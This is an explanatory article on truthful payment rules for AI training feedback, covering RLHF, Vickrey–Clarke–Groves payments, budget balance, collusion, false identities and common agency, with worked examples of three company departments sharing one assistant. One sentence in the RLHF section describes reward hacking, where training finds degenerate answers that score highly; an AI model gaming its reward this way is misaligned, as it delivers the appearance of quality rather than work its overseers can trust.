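# Truthful payment for AI training feedback when several overseers have private preferences

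## The problem and its terms

Truthful payment for AI training feedback is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for groups whose members hold private information and act in their own interest. It arises when several people or organisations oversee, train or pay for one AI system and each alone knows what it wants from that system. The developer has to rely on their reports, and an overseer can often bring the system closer to its own wishes by misreporting them. A suitable payment rule can remove that advantage. Economists developed the best-known rules from the 1960s onwards for auctions and public projects, and in the 2020s computer scientists began to apply them to training large language models. Economists call the overseers principals and the party that acts for them, here usually the AI system or the firm that runs it, the agent.

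Suppose that the legal, support and sales departments of a company share one assistant, which a developer makes by fine-tuning (further training) an existing language model. The departments disagree about how cautious it should be. On a scale from 0 (the assistant never hedges) to 10 (it hedges every answer and refers the user to a lawyer), legal wants 9, support wants 4 and sales wants 2. The developer asks each department for its preferred level and aims for the average, which is 5 if everyone is honest. If the other two are honest, legal can raise the average to 5.33 by reporting 10, sales can lower it to 4.33 by reporting 0, and support can get exactly the 4 it wants by reporting 1. Once all three have adjusted to one another, legal reports 10, support 2 and sales 0, so the developer aims for 4. No department can then do better by changing its report alone. Although legal exaggerated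 too, the result is further from what it wants than if everyone had been honest.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes customers such as departments of one company, or hospitals in one city with different specialities. They share core values but differ in focus, and a separate model for each would cost too much.

### How human feedback trains a model

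Real training does not work on a single number. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, divides into three stages. The developer first trains a base model on a small set of good demonstrations, which gives it the right style and format. People then compare pairs of answers from this initial model and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the choices people made. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

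$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Only the differences count: adding ten points to every score would leave all the predictions as they were.

In the last stage, the developer trains the model to maximise the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers depart from the old ones. Because the reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, training without the penalty tends to find degenerate answers that happen to score highly, which is called reward hacking. The best model under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each answer y by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales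 the results so that they sum to one.

Developers usually pool all the comparisons, whoever made them, and fit a single reward model to them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this as a voting rule that nobody chose. When the raters are of different types, the standard fit orders the answers by a Borda count, which ranks answers by their average rank and which voters can manipulate. For example, a sales employee whose second choice is the lawyers' favourite answer may improve the chances of her first choice by marking the lawyers' favourite down in every comparison. She can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to submit. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model but have the same aggregation problem, as Rawat points out.

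Alternatively, each overseer can submit a reward model, and the developer trains on the sum or the average. Sun and colleagues study this version and weight each group's reward model by the group's size. Suppose the developer averages three reward models, and the legal department overstates a hedged answer's lead over a blunt one by three points. The average lead rises by one point. By the formula above, with λ set to 1, the odds of the hedged answer grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, which turns an even chance into 73 per cent. With λ set to 2, the factor is 1.6 and the chance 62 per cent, so a heavier penalty weakens the manipulation without removing it. Rescaling the reports does not remove it either. Sun and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale, which stops a department from multiplying every score by a hundred, but a department can still submit a polarised report that scores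 its least favoured answers even lower than it really rates them. They prove that, without payments, a group can gain from some misreport under most conditions.

### The terms, applied to the three departments

To use a payment rule, we have to express preferences in money. Suppose each department values an assistant that fits it perfectly at 100, in thousands of dollars a year, and that this value falls by the square of the distance between the assistant's caution and the department's ideal. At the honest average of 5, the assistant is four points from legal's ideal, so legal values it at 100 − 16 = 84. Support values it at 99 and sales at 91. These valuations are the departments' *private preferences*. Legal knows that its ideal is 9, but the developer and the other departments can't look it up.

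A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the reports into an outcome and a payment for each participant. "Average the three reports and charge each department 20" is a mechanism, though a poor one. In the fine-tuning setting, a mechanism consists of a training rule and a payment rule. Sun and colleagues note that most earlier work on training with several preferences amounts to the special case in which every payment is zero. *Quasi-linear utility* is the value of the outcome minus the money paid, so legal's utility under the averaging mechanism above is 84 − 20 = 64. The definition assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a department however much it has already spent, which simplifies proofs but is doubtful for a department near the end of its annual budget.

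*Welfare* is the sum of all the overseers' values minus the cost of producing the outcome. If training costs 60, the honest outcome has a welfare of 84 + 99 + 91 − 60 = 214. An outcome is *efficient* if no other has higher welfare, and in this example the efficient level of caution is 5. The three exaggerated reports produce a level of 4, which has a welfare of 211, so exaggerating loses the company 3. Efficiency depends only on the total, not on how it is distributed. A developer who wanted to spare the worst-off department would choose 5.5. Papers also differ in what they subtract. Alon, Lavi and colleagues (2021), in *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*, subtract the agent's cost of effort, whereas Sun and colleagues subtract the penalty for drift from the initial model, so "efficient" in their setting means best after that penalty.

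*Dominant-strategy truthfulness* (also strategyproofness, or DSIC, for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility) means that honest reporting is best for each overseer whatever the others report. Averaging the reports and charging a flat fee fails this test. If support and sales report 4 and 2, legal gets a value of 84 by honestly reporting 9 and about 86.6 by reporting 10, and it pays 20 either way. Researchers who train mechanisms by machine learning call the most a participant can gain by misreporting its regret, which is about 2.6 for legal here. An and Du describe how these researchers use regret as a measure of failure. Under a truthful mechanism, regret is zero for every combination of reports, so legal doesn't need to guess whether sales is honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment makes honest reporting a dominant strategy by charging each participant the loss that its presence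 causes the others.

*Individual rationality* (IR) means that an overseer who reports honestly is never worse off than if it had stayed out. Legal keeps 64 after its fee, so it gains by joining if staying out is worth nothing. Both Alon and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use zero as the benchmark, and whether IR holds can depend on that choice. Suppose sales could refuse to pay and still use an assistant the developer had trained on the other two honest reports. That assistant would sit at 6.5 and be worth 79.75 to sales, more than the 71 that sales keeps after paying to join. A benchmark of zero therefore suits a service that can exclude those who do not pay, but it fits a shared office tool much less well.

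*Limited liability* (LL) means that the agent never has to pay the overseers. If the departments pay the developer by results and the assistant turns out to be useless, they may withhold payment but cannot charge the developer. *Budget balance* means that the payments collected equal the payments made. Three fees of 20 each exactly cover a training bill of 60. Fees of 15 each would leave the company to cover the other 15, and fees of 25 each would leave an unallocated surplus of 15.

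### Who pays whom

Papers on this topic use similar names for three different payments, and a guarantee that is essential for one can be trivial for another.

Overseers may pay the agent for what it achieves, an arrangement called a contract. When several principals contract with one agent, economists call it common agency. Clients who share a freelancer, for example, see the finished work but not the effort behind it, so they can tie their payments only to results. In the model of Alon and colleagues, the principals first report how much they value each possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action that the principals cannot see and bears its cost. The action affects how likely each outcome is, and each principal then pays an amount that depends on the actual outcome and on all the principals' reports. The three departments would have such a contract if they paid the developer more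 in months with fewer customer complaints.

Limited liability matters most in a contract, because the party that does the work can rarely absorb the losses of those who ordered it. Without it, a risk-neutral agent could buy the whole project and carry all the risk, which is an easy but unrealistic solution. Alon and colleagues require individual rationality, the condition for willing participation, for the principals. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (2024) applies it to the agent, and secures it by assuming that the agent can always choose an action that costs nothing. Since payments are never negative, such an agent can always avoid a negative payoff.

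Overseers pay the developer a fee for influence that depends on what they report, whatever the assistant later achieves. Sun and colleagues have the provider announce the training rule and the payment rule in advance. The groups then report their preferences, and the provider trains the model and charges each group once. They assume that the provider carries out the training it announced, so hidden effort plays no part. The fee is meant to make exaggeration expensive, so dominant-strategy truthfulness is the most important guarantee. An equal split would be enough if the only aim were to recover the cost of training. Individual rationality is the next most important guarantee, since customers can leave. The same departments could well pay one developer both a bonus for results and a fee for influence, but only the bonus would give the developer a reason to work harder.

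A wage runs in the opposite direction, from a platform to the people who rate answers. Most hired raters will never use the finished model and care about their pay and the effort the task takes. The first requirement is therefore individual rationality for the rater, which means that the pay must cover the time careful judgement takes. If it covers only a quick guess, careful raters leave or start guessing. The platform also has to reward honest opinions that nobody can check directly. For this, Rawat points to peer prediction, an older set of methods that pay a rater according to how her answers relate to those of other raters.

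### Misreported preferences and careless ratings

A misleading label may come from someone trying to influence the model or from someone who was inattentive. Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers together, but they call for different remedies. To misreport strategically, a person needs a stake in the model and some idea of how reports shape it. An and Du accordingly see the danger as arising when annotators understand the aggregation rule. A fee for influence is meant to deter strategic misreporting, but it does nothing about a bored rater who doesn't want to influence the model. Nor will a bonus for careful work stop a sales department from misreporting if it expects to gain far more from a bolder assistant.

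Inattention and exaggeration also affect the data differently. If attentive raters prefer a hedged answer to a blunt one 90 per cent of the time, the hedged answer leads by 2.2 points in the reward model. If the raters guess at random on one comparison in five, the share falls to 82 per cent and the lead to 1.5 points. Collecting more ratings of the same quality does not restore the missing 0.7 points. The hedged answer still ranks first, but the smaller lead keeps the trained model closer to the initial one than it should be. Exaggeration by legal would widen the gap, and exaggeration by sales would narrow or reverse it.

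A rater can be careful and honest and still be wrong. A support employee without legal training may prefer a fluent answer that gets the law wrong, and rewarding honesty won't correct her rating because she is already honest. In other cases, legal and sales staff can label the same pair of answers in opposite ways and both be truthful. An and Du argue that training should capture this variation. If a platform docks pay for every minority label, lawyers who are outnumbered by sales staff have a reason to copy the sales staff's labels.

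Sun and colleagues distinguish misreporting from error in their model. A group decides which reward model to report, and the provider may then work from a slightly distorted version of it, for instance because the provider estimates the group's valuation from a limited sample of answers. Even a payment rule that is exactly truthful in theory can leave a small gain from misreporting when the provider applies it to such estimates.

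## 1961–1983: payments that make honesty the best report

The three departments could vote on whether the assistant's style should be cautious, balanced or fast, with one vote each and ties going to cautious. Suppose the legal department votes for cautious and the support department votes for balanced. Sales likes fast best, balanced second and cautious least. If sales votes for fast, the three styles tie and cautious wins, so it does better to hide its first choice and vote for balanced, which then wins. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use an election of this form to introduce the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which explains why a cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem.

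The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when there are at least three alternatives and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these defects: one fixed voter always gets her favourite, some alternative can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Mark Satterthwaite published his proof in 1975. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard had already proved a more general result that also covers procedures without rankings. Only trivial procedures give every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want, so replacing the ballots with points or several rounds of voting would not help.

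Making the choice partly random helps little. As Conitzer and Walsh explain, Gibbard proved in 1977 that a truthful random rule must work by randomly picking a rule in which either at most one voter affects the outcome or at most two alternatives can win. The developer could pick one department at random and adopt its favourite style, but that would ignore the other two departments.

The theorem no longer applies if the voters' possible preferences are limited. For example, if each department has one ideal level on a scale of caution, the developer can choose the median report, and no department gains by lying, even without payments. Money also limits preferences. When an outcome consists of a style and a payment from each department, every department prefers to pay less for the same style, so most of the rankings that the theorem allows cannot occur. Money also lets a department show how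 much it cares, which it cannot do with a ranking.

### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys a good from all its producers and resells it to all its users. The agency needs honest supply and demand schedules to find the right quantity, but large traders would distort theirs to move the price. For each successive unit, the agency therefore pays a producer the price that would have prevailed if the producer had stopped at that unit. The producer's report then determines how much it sells but not the terms it faces, so misreporting can only lead the producer to sell too much or too little.

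Vickrey proposed selling a single object to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7, and would still pay 7 with any other bid above 7. When the winner pays his own bid instead, bidders have to guess what the others will do. Vickrey calculated that in this case, if bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common maximum, each of N bidders offers (N − 1)/N of his value, which is two-thirds when there are three bidders.

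Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) applied the idea to goods that everyone shares, as the departments share their assistant. Clarke first assigns each participant a share of the cost. Each participant then declares what he would pay for each level of output. His fixed charge depends on his assigned share and on the level the group would have chosen if he had declared nothing. He also pays a variable charge, or receives a rebate, for the shift from that level to the actual one. This charge is the cost of supplying the shift minus what the others would pay for it. He cannot alter the fixed charge, and the variable charge gives him a reason to take account of everyone else when he asks for more or less.

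Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, modelled a company whose head coordinates several divisions. Each division manager knows things that the head does not, and may gain by sending false information. Groves's scheme adds to each division's own profit the profits that the head expects the other divisions to make, given all the messages, and subtracts a fixed amount. Each manager then wants the head to maximise the whole company's profit, so the head doesn't need to check the messages independently, or to know which decisions were right in order to punish wrong ones. Groves proved that reporting honestly and deciding well is each manager's best choice if the other managers do the same. When participants only report values and take no further decisions, honesty is best whatever the others do.

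### The payment and the proof

Let v_j(a) be the value that overseer j reports for outcome a. The developer chooses the outcome a* with the highest total of reported values, and overseer i pays

$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

where v₋ᵢ stands for the other overseers' reports and hᵢ is any amount that the developer calculates from those reports alone. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule in this form.

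Honesty is a dominant strategy for each overseer. Overseer i's utility is its true value for a* plus the total value that the others report for a*, minus hᵢ, which it cannot change. It therefore wants the outcome with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. If it reports honestly, the developer maximises this same sum, so a false report cannot make it better off. This holds whether or not the other reports are true.

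The proof requires that utility is quasi-linear, that the developer finds the best outcome, and that each overseer knows its own values. Clarke recognised that members of a large group have little reason to work out their values, and he expected people with unusual tastes to form groups that would report for them.

Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total that the others could have reached without overseer i:

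$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

This is the loss that overseer i causes the others, and it is never negative. An honest overseer's utility is the highest total value for everyone minus the highest total value for the others alone. If no overseer has a negative value for any outcome, this difference cannot be negative, because the developer could choose the outcome with the highest total value for the others, and adding overseer i's value for it would not lower the total. Individual rationality therefore holds.

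This can fail when values are negative. Suppose legal values the fast style at −4 because it would expose legal to lawsuits. Sales values the fast style at 9, and everyone values the cautious style at 0. The developer chooses fast. Legal pays nothing, since fast would have won without legal's report, but it still ends at −4 and would rather stay out if that spared it the lawsuits.

### A choice between two styles

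Suppose now that the departments choose between a cautious and a fast style, which they value as follows, in thousands of dollars.

| Department | Value of cautious | Value of fast | Others' best total without it | Others' total at the chosen style | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sales | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Support | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

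Cautious wins by 8 to 5. Without legal, fast would have won by 5 to 2, so legal pays the 3 that its presence costs the others. Neither sales nor support changes the result, so neither pays. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the rule more briefly for choices between two options: whoever changes the decision pays the net value the others place on the opposite decision.

If sales reports 9 for fast, fast wins by 9 to 8. Sales then pays 8, the value the others lose, for a style worth 5 to it, a net loss of 3. Legal cannot save money by understating its value either. It pays 3 for any report above 3, and if it reports below 3, it loses the cautious style, which is worth 6 to it.

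The same charge removes the gain from exaggerating on the caution scale. Suppose legal, support and sales honestly report their ideals of 9, 4 and 2. Leaving legal out would lower the level from 5 to 3 and raise the total for support and sales from 190 to 198, so legal pays the difference of 8. Support pays 0.5 and sales pays 4.5. If legal reports 10 instead of 9, its payment rises by about 2.9, more than the 2.6 it gains from the higher level.

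### Why no other payment will do

Honesty and efficiency are compatible for every value legal might have only if legal pays exactly 3 more under the cautious style than under the fast one. Suppose legal pays nothing for the fast style. If the cautious style is priced at 2 and legal's true value for it is 2.5, the fast style is efficient, by 5 to 4.5, but legal can report 6, get the cautious style and gain 0.5. If the price is 4 and legal's true value is 3.5, the cautious style is efficient, by 5.5 to 5, but legal does better by understating its value and paying nothing. The developer can still add the same amount to both payments, provided it does not depend on legal's report, and the term hᵢ represents this option.

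Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the mechanisms with dominant strategies and efficient outcomes are exactly those that Groves proposed. Such results are less useful if they require that participants could hold any valuation. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended uniqueness to any set of possible valuations in which a smooth path joins every pair. This includes convex sets, which contain every weighted average of any two valuations in them. He also gave an example in which gaps in the set destroy uniqueness. The same can happen with the departments. If everyone knew that legal's value for the cautious style was either 0 or 6, any price between 0 and 6 would keep it honest. A similar uniqueness theorem holds for contracts when the agent's effort is hidden.

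By the revelation principle, if a procedure gives every participant a dominant strategy, a mechanism that asks for their preferences can produce the same outcomes and make honesty dominant. Replacing the reports with several rounds of bidding would therefore not make more outcomes achievable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Gibbard with the first version of the principle, which several economists then extended to procedures in which strategies are best only on average. Conitzer and Walsh caution that the principle assumes participants can compute their best strategies, however complex, and that some procedures do better than any truthful one when they cannot.

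### The money left over

If the developer kept legal's payment of 3, it would profit from disagreement among the departments. Sharing the payment equally would refund 1 to each department, but support could then gain by reporting 0 instead of 2. Cautious would still win, by 6 to 5, but legal would pay 5, and support's refund would rise to 1.67. Vickrey had the opposite problem, a deficit, because his agency paid producers more than it collected from users. He found that every change that reduced the deficit either needed outside information about the right price or restored the incentive to misreport.

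Even with only two departments, no choice of hᵢ can balance the budget exactly in every case. Suppose legal values the cautious style at x and sales values the fast style at y, each anywhere from 0 to 4. The highest possible welfare is the larger of x and y. The Groves payments add up to a function of y plus a function of x, minus this welfare, so the budget always balances only if welfare equals the sum of those two functions. In that case, the welfare at (0, 0) and (4, 4) would have the same sum as the welfare at (0, 4) and (4, 0). But the first sum is 0 + 4 = 4 and the second is 4 + 4 = 8. By the uniqueness theorem, no other kind of payment can balance the budget in every case without giving up honesty or efficiency.

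Exact balance is possible in some special cases, including the scale of caution, where the three Clarke payments total 13. If the developer refunds to each department one-sixth of the squared distance between the other two departments' ideals, legal receives 0.67, support 8.17 and sales 4.17, which adds up to 13. No department can influence its own refund, so honesty remains dominant. The method depends on everyone knowing that each department's value falls by exactly the square of the distance. If departments could also differ in how much they minded each step, these refunds would no longer match the payments.

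Clarke thought the surplus would usually be negligible. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, he estimated it as a share of the total cost:

$$E = \frac{D^2/2}{n - 1}$$

Here n is the number of participants and D is the relative gap between a participant's assigned share and the price the participant faces at the chosen level. With eleven participants and a gap of 10 per cent, the surplus is 0.05 per cent of the cost. But if three departments disagree sharply and each pays a third of the training bill of 60 plus its Clarke charge, the surplus is 13, more than a fifth of the bill.

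Later work tried to return as much of the surplus as possible. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) describe the aim as finding the smallest payments that keep the mechanism truthful and efficient without an outside subsidy. Ruggiero Cavallo's 2006 proposal gives each of n participants 1/n of the smallest surplus that could have arisen given the others' reports. Since this minimum never exceeds the actual surplus, the refunds cannot cause a deficit.

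Suppose five departments bid 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a month of the developer's time. The highest bidder wins and pays 8. Each department is refunded a fifth of the smallest surplus possible given the other four bids, which is the second-highest of those bids. That is 6 for the top two bidders and 8 for the rest, so the refunds total 7.2 and only 0.8 leaves the group. When the third-highest bid is close to zero, the same rule may return as little as 60 per cent of the surplus. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer found the refund rule that returns the largest share in the worst case, which is 73 per cent with five bidders and 98 per cent with ten.

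But Cavallo's rule returns nothing for the choice between two styles. Any one department could have prevented all payments by changing its report: legal could have sided with sales, sales could have reported zero for both styles, or support could have reported a much higher value for the cautious style. The smallest possible surplus is therefore zero for every department. A shared model is more like this choice than like an auction for the developer's time, unless the developer knows as much about the overseers' preferences as it did on the scale of caution.

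### Honest on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance exactly if honesty only has to be best on average. Their mechanism makes honest reporting a Bayesian equilibrium, which means that honesty gives each participant the highest expected utility if the others are honest and everyone knows the probabilities of one another's possible values. Each participant receives the total value that the others can expect to get, given its report, and the others share the cost equally. Since each payment passes from some participants to others, the total is always zero. A participant's expected utility is the expected welfare of the whole group, minus an amount that the participant cannot influence.

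Suppose legal values the cautious style at 2 or 6 and sales values the fast style at 1 or 5, with all combinations equally likely. If legal reports 2, sales can expect 2.5, because fast wins whenever sales has a value of 5. If legal reports 6, sales can expect 0. If sales reports 1, cautious always wins and legal can expect 4, and if sales reports 5, legal can expect 3. Each department earns the amount that the other can expect given its report, and legal pays sales what sales earns minus what legal earns. When legal reports 6 and sales reports 5, legal pays 3 − 0 = 3. If legal's true value is 6, it ends with 2.5 on average by reporting honestly and 2 by reporting 2.

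But the result depends on what legal knows about sales. If legal learns that sales has a value of only 1, it can gain by lying. When it honestly reports 6, it pays 4 and ends with 2. If it reports 2 instead, it still gets the cautious style but pays only 1.5 and ends with 4.5. The developer also needs the right probabilities to calculate the payments. The mechanism therefore suits overseers with a long shared history better than strangers, although departments that know one another well may also learn each other's values, which could give them a reason to misreport.

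The balanced mechanism can also violate individual rationality, the requirement that no participant expects to lose by taking part. Suppose a hospital owns case records that a network of clinics wants in a model's training data. The hospital's cost of releasing the records and the clinics' value for them are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 60. Under the balanced mechanism, clinics that value the records at 0 still pay the hospital 20 on average. A hospital with a cost of 60 never releases its records but receives 10 on average. Even if the hospital always returned 10, clinics that value the records at 0 would still lose 10 on average and refuse to take part.

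Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can remove this difficulty. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller with independent private values, each spread continuously over an interval. The intervals overlap, so trade is sometimes efficient and sometimes not. No efficient mechanism can then make honest reporting a Bayesian equilibrium and ensure that neither trader expects to lose by taking part, unless it receives an outside subsidy. The result also holds if honesty must be a dominant strategy, since that is a stronger requirement.

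For the hospital and the clinics, the necessary subsidy averages 10, which equals their average combined gain from using the records efficiently. The best rule without a subsidy releases the records only when the clinics' value exceeds the hospital's cost by at least 15, and it captures about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Under Groves payments, if the hospital's cost is 20 and the clinics' value is 50, the clinics pay 20 but the hospital must receive 50, so someone else must supply the other 30.

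This result depends on the hospital's right to refuse. When legal, sales and support choose a style, no style has negative value for any of them and staying out is worth zero, so Clarke's payments satisfy individual rationality and leave a surplus instead of a deficit. An overseer that contributes its own data, or that a model could harm, is more like the hospital.

### Collusion and false identities

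Dominant-strategy truthfulness protects against one overseer misreporting alone, but not against several coordinating their reports. Suppose legal and support each value the cautious style at 2, and sales values the fast style at 5. If all three report honestly, fast wins by 5 to 4 and sales pays 4. If legal and support agree to report 100 each, cautious wins by 200 to 5. Neither pays anything, because cautious would still have won with only the other's report of 100. Legal and support each gain 2, sales loses its net gain of 1, and welfare falls from 5 to 4.

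Under such an agreement, whoever exaggerates first takes a risk. If legal reports 100 but support reports its true 2, legal pays 3 for a style worth 2 to it. Keeping reports secret and not revealing which overseers agree makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. But once each expects the other to report 100, neither can gain by returning to honesty, so they need no enforceable contract. A ceiling on reports may not prevent this. With a ceiling of 6, which still lets sales report its true 5, two reports of 6 would defeat sales without either colluder paying anything.

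Vickrey set collusion aside by assuming that traders were too numerous, naive or isolated to act together. Clarke argued that participants in groups of moderate size would gain little from colluding, and that collusion would not move output away from the efficient level. His argument concerns agreements to reduce the surplus, but legal and support collude to get the style they want, and their agreement changes the outcome. A company can forbid such agreements between its departments, or compare their reports with evidence such as past spending, but neither measure is part of the payment rule.

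One overseer can produce the same effect by posing as several. In the earlier example, with values of 6 and 2 for cautious against 5 for fast, sales lost 3 by reporting 9. If it opens two accounts and reports 9 from each, fast wins by 18 to 8. Either account alone would have beaten the other side's 8, so neither pays, and sales gets a style worth 5 for nothing. Legal can also profit without exaggerating its total. Splitting its value of 6 into two reports of 3 reduces its payment from 3 to zero, because removing either report would leave a tie at 5. In Vickrey's market, by contrast, producers gain by merging, since larger units receive better terms.

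Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that when people bid for combinations of goods, no efficient auction rule can make false names unprofitable in every case. VCG payments are safe from false names if the amount each bidder adds to the highest possible welfare shrinks as more bidders join. The two sales accounts violate this condition because the first report of 9 raises the highest reported total from 8 to 9, but the second raises it from 9 to 18.

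The most direct remedy is to verify identities. This is easy when the overseers are departments of one company, but much harder when they are anonymous users of a public service, who can open accounts at almost no cost. The developer could instead charge a fee for each account. The fee would have to be at least 2.5 to deter the sales department from opening two accounts, but the support department, which has only 2 at stake, would then prefer not to take part.

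## 1986–2019: several principals paying one agent

A Clarke payment requires someone who can collect a report from every department and impose one rule on them all. Often nobody has that authority, and each overseer offers the developer money for what it wants. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this situation in two 1986 papers. The principals can see what the agent does in the menu auction model, but only the results in the common agency model.

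### Offers for a visible choice

In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston have each bidder simultaneously submit a menu of payments, one for each action the agent might take. The agent takes the action with the highest total offer minus its own cost, and each bidder pays what it offered for that action. Offers can be zero but not negative. The bidders know one another's values, but the agent doesn't need to know them.

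Let g_i(s) be bidder i's value for action s, f_i(s) its offer and d(s) the agent's cost. The agent maximises the sum of all the offers minus d(s), and bidder i keeps g_i(s) − f_i(s). In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing its own menu alone. This requires that the chosen action s* maximises, for every bidder i,

$$g_i(s) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(s) - d(s)$$

In equilibrium, no other action can give bidder i and the agent a higher joint payoff than s*, given the other bidders' offers. Otherwise bidder i could pay the agent to switch and keep part of the gain. Each bidder must also offer nothing for some action that the agent likes as much as s*, since the bidder could otherwise lower its offers without changing the agent's choice.

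Bernheim and Whinston's example concerns an object that can be divided in two. It could be two free weeks of a developer's time, for which departments A and B make offers. A values the first week at 6, the second at 5 and both together at 8. B values the first week at 5, the second at 6 and both together at 7. The developer doesn't mind who gets which week. It is efficient for A to have the first week and B the second, which gives a total value of 12, but the example has several equilibria, including these three:

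| A offers | B offers | Result | A keeps | B keeps | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for both weeks | 7 for both weeks | A gets both | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 for the second, 6 for both | 3 for the first, 6 for both | A gets the second, B the first | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 for the first, 3 for both | 1 for the first, 2 for the second, 3 for both | A gets the first, B the second | 5 | 4 | 3 |

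When both departments bid only for the whole fortnight, A would have to offer at least 7 to get the first week alone, which is worth only 6 to it. B faces the same obstacle with the second week. When the departments end up with the wrong weeks, A does not bid for the first week because B does not bid for the second, and vice versa. Bernheim and Whinston doubt that uncertainty about values would remove such equilibria. A department that expects no serious offer for some option may still have no reason to make one itself.

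### What "truthful" means here

Bernheim and Whinston call the efficient equilibrium in the table a truthful equilibrium. Each bidder offers its value for an action minus a fixed amount that it keeps, or nothing if the difference is negative:

$$f_i(s) = \max\{g_i(s) - n_i,\; 0\}$$

Here n_i is what bidder i keeps in equilibrium. A keeps 5, so it offers 6 − 5 = 1 for the first week, 8 − 5 = 3 for both weeks and nothing for the second week alone. The difference between any two of a bidder's positive offers equals the difference between its values for those two actions. The agent therefore maximizes welfare when it chooses the action that earns it the most.

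Every menu auction of this kind has at least one truthful equilibrium, and all truthful equilibria are efficient. Bernheim and Whinston also prove that a bidder loses nothing by restricting itself to truthful offers, because its best replies to any set of rival offers include a truthful one. Their strongest argument for expecting truthful equilibria applies when bidders can talk to each other but cannot sign binding agreements. If A and B are both bidding 7 for the whole fortnight, they can agree to switch to the truthful offers, which raises A's gain from 1 to 5 and B's from 0 to 4. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement. Truthful equilibria are immune to such joint changes, and any other equilibrium that is also immune gives the bidders the same payoffs as a truthful one.

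Truthful offers in a menu auction are not truthful in the dominant-strategy sense. A bidder reveals how much more it values one action than another, but it understates the level of its values by n_i, and the right n_i depends on what everyone else offers. If B offered nothing for any week, A could get both weeks for a token sum. A therefore has to know or guess B's values, whereas under Clarke's rule it could report its own values without knowing anything about B.

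With two bidders and an agent who has no preferences of its own, the truthful equilibrium still leads to the Clarke payments. A pays 1, because B gets 6 from one week and would get 7 from both. B pays 2, which is A's corresponding loss. With more bidders, the equilibrium payments can differ from the Clarke payments. In the earlier choice between two styles, legal valued the cautious style at 6, support valued it at 2 and sales valued the fast style at 5. The Clarke payments were 3 for legal and nothing for the others. If the departments make separate offers, legal and support must together match the 5 that sales will offer for the fast style. Any split in which legal pays from 3 to 5 and support pays the rest is a truthful equilibrium.

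Legal and support therefore still have to coordinate. Legal would like to pay 3 and support nothing. If they make those offers, their total of 3 loses to sales' offer, and the developer builds a fast assistant worth 3 less to the company than the cautious one. The equilibrium conditions rule out this outcome only if each department correctly anticipates the other's offer.

The developer earns more when its principals disagree. With two bidders, it receives A's value for A's favourite outcome plus B's value for B's favourite, minus the highest joint value. In the example, that is 8 + 7 − 12 = 3. If A's value for both weeks rose from 8 to 10, A would still keep 5, because the efficient division would not change, but B would have to pay 4 instead of 2, and the developer would receive the extra 2. A principal's influence also depends on how cheaply it can reward the agent. If a dollar's worth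 of effort by one principal benefits the agent twice as much as a dollar's worth by another, the agent gives the first principal's values double weight.

These results assume quasi-linear utility, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a principal. Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman showed in 1997 that truthful equilibria remain efficient without this assumption. Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, goes further and allows one principal's payment to affect another's welfare, as when departments draw on a common budget. Truthful equilibria can still be efficient in this setting, under certain conditions. One of his conditions excludes cases in which a different set of payments would make all the principals and the agent better off without changing the agent's action.

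### Payments for results

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals paying one agent whose action they cannot observe. The principals simultaneously announce what they will pay for each possible outcome. The agent sees these schedules and either declines or chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the outcomes. The principals then observe the outcome and pay accordingly. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains, and their payments can be negative.

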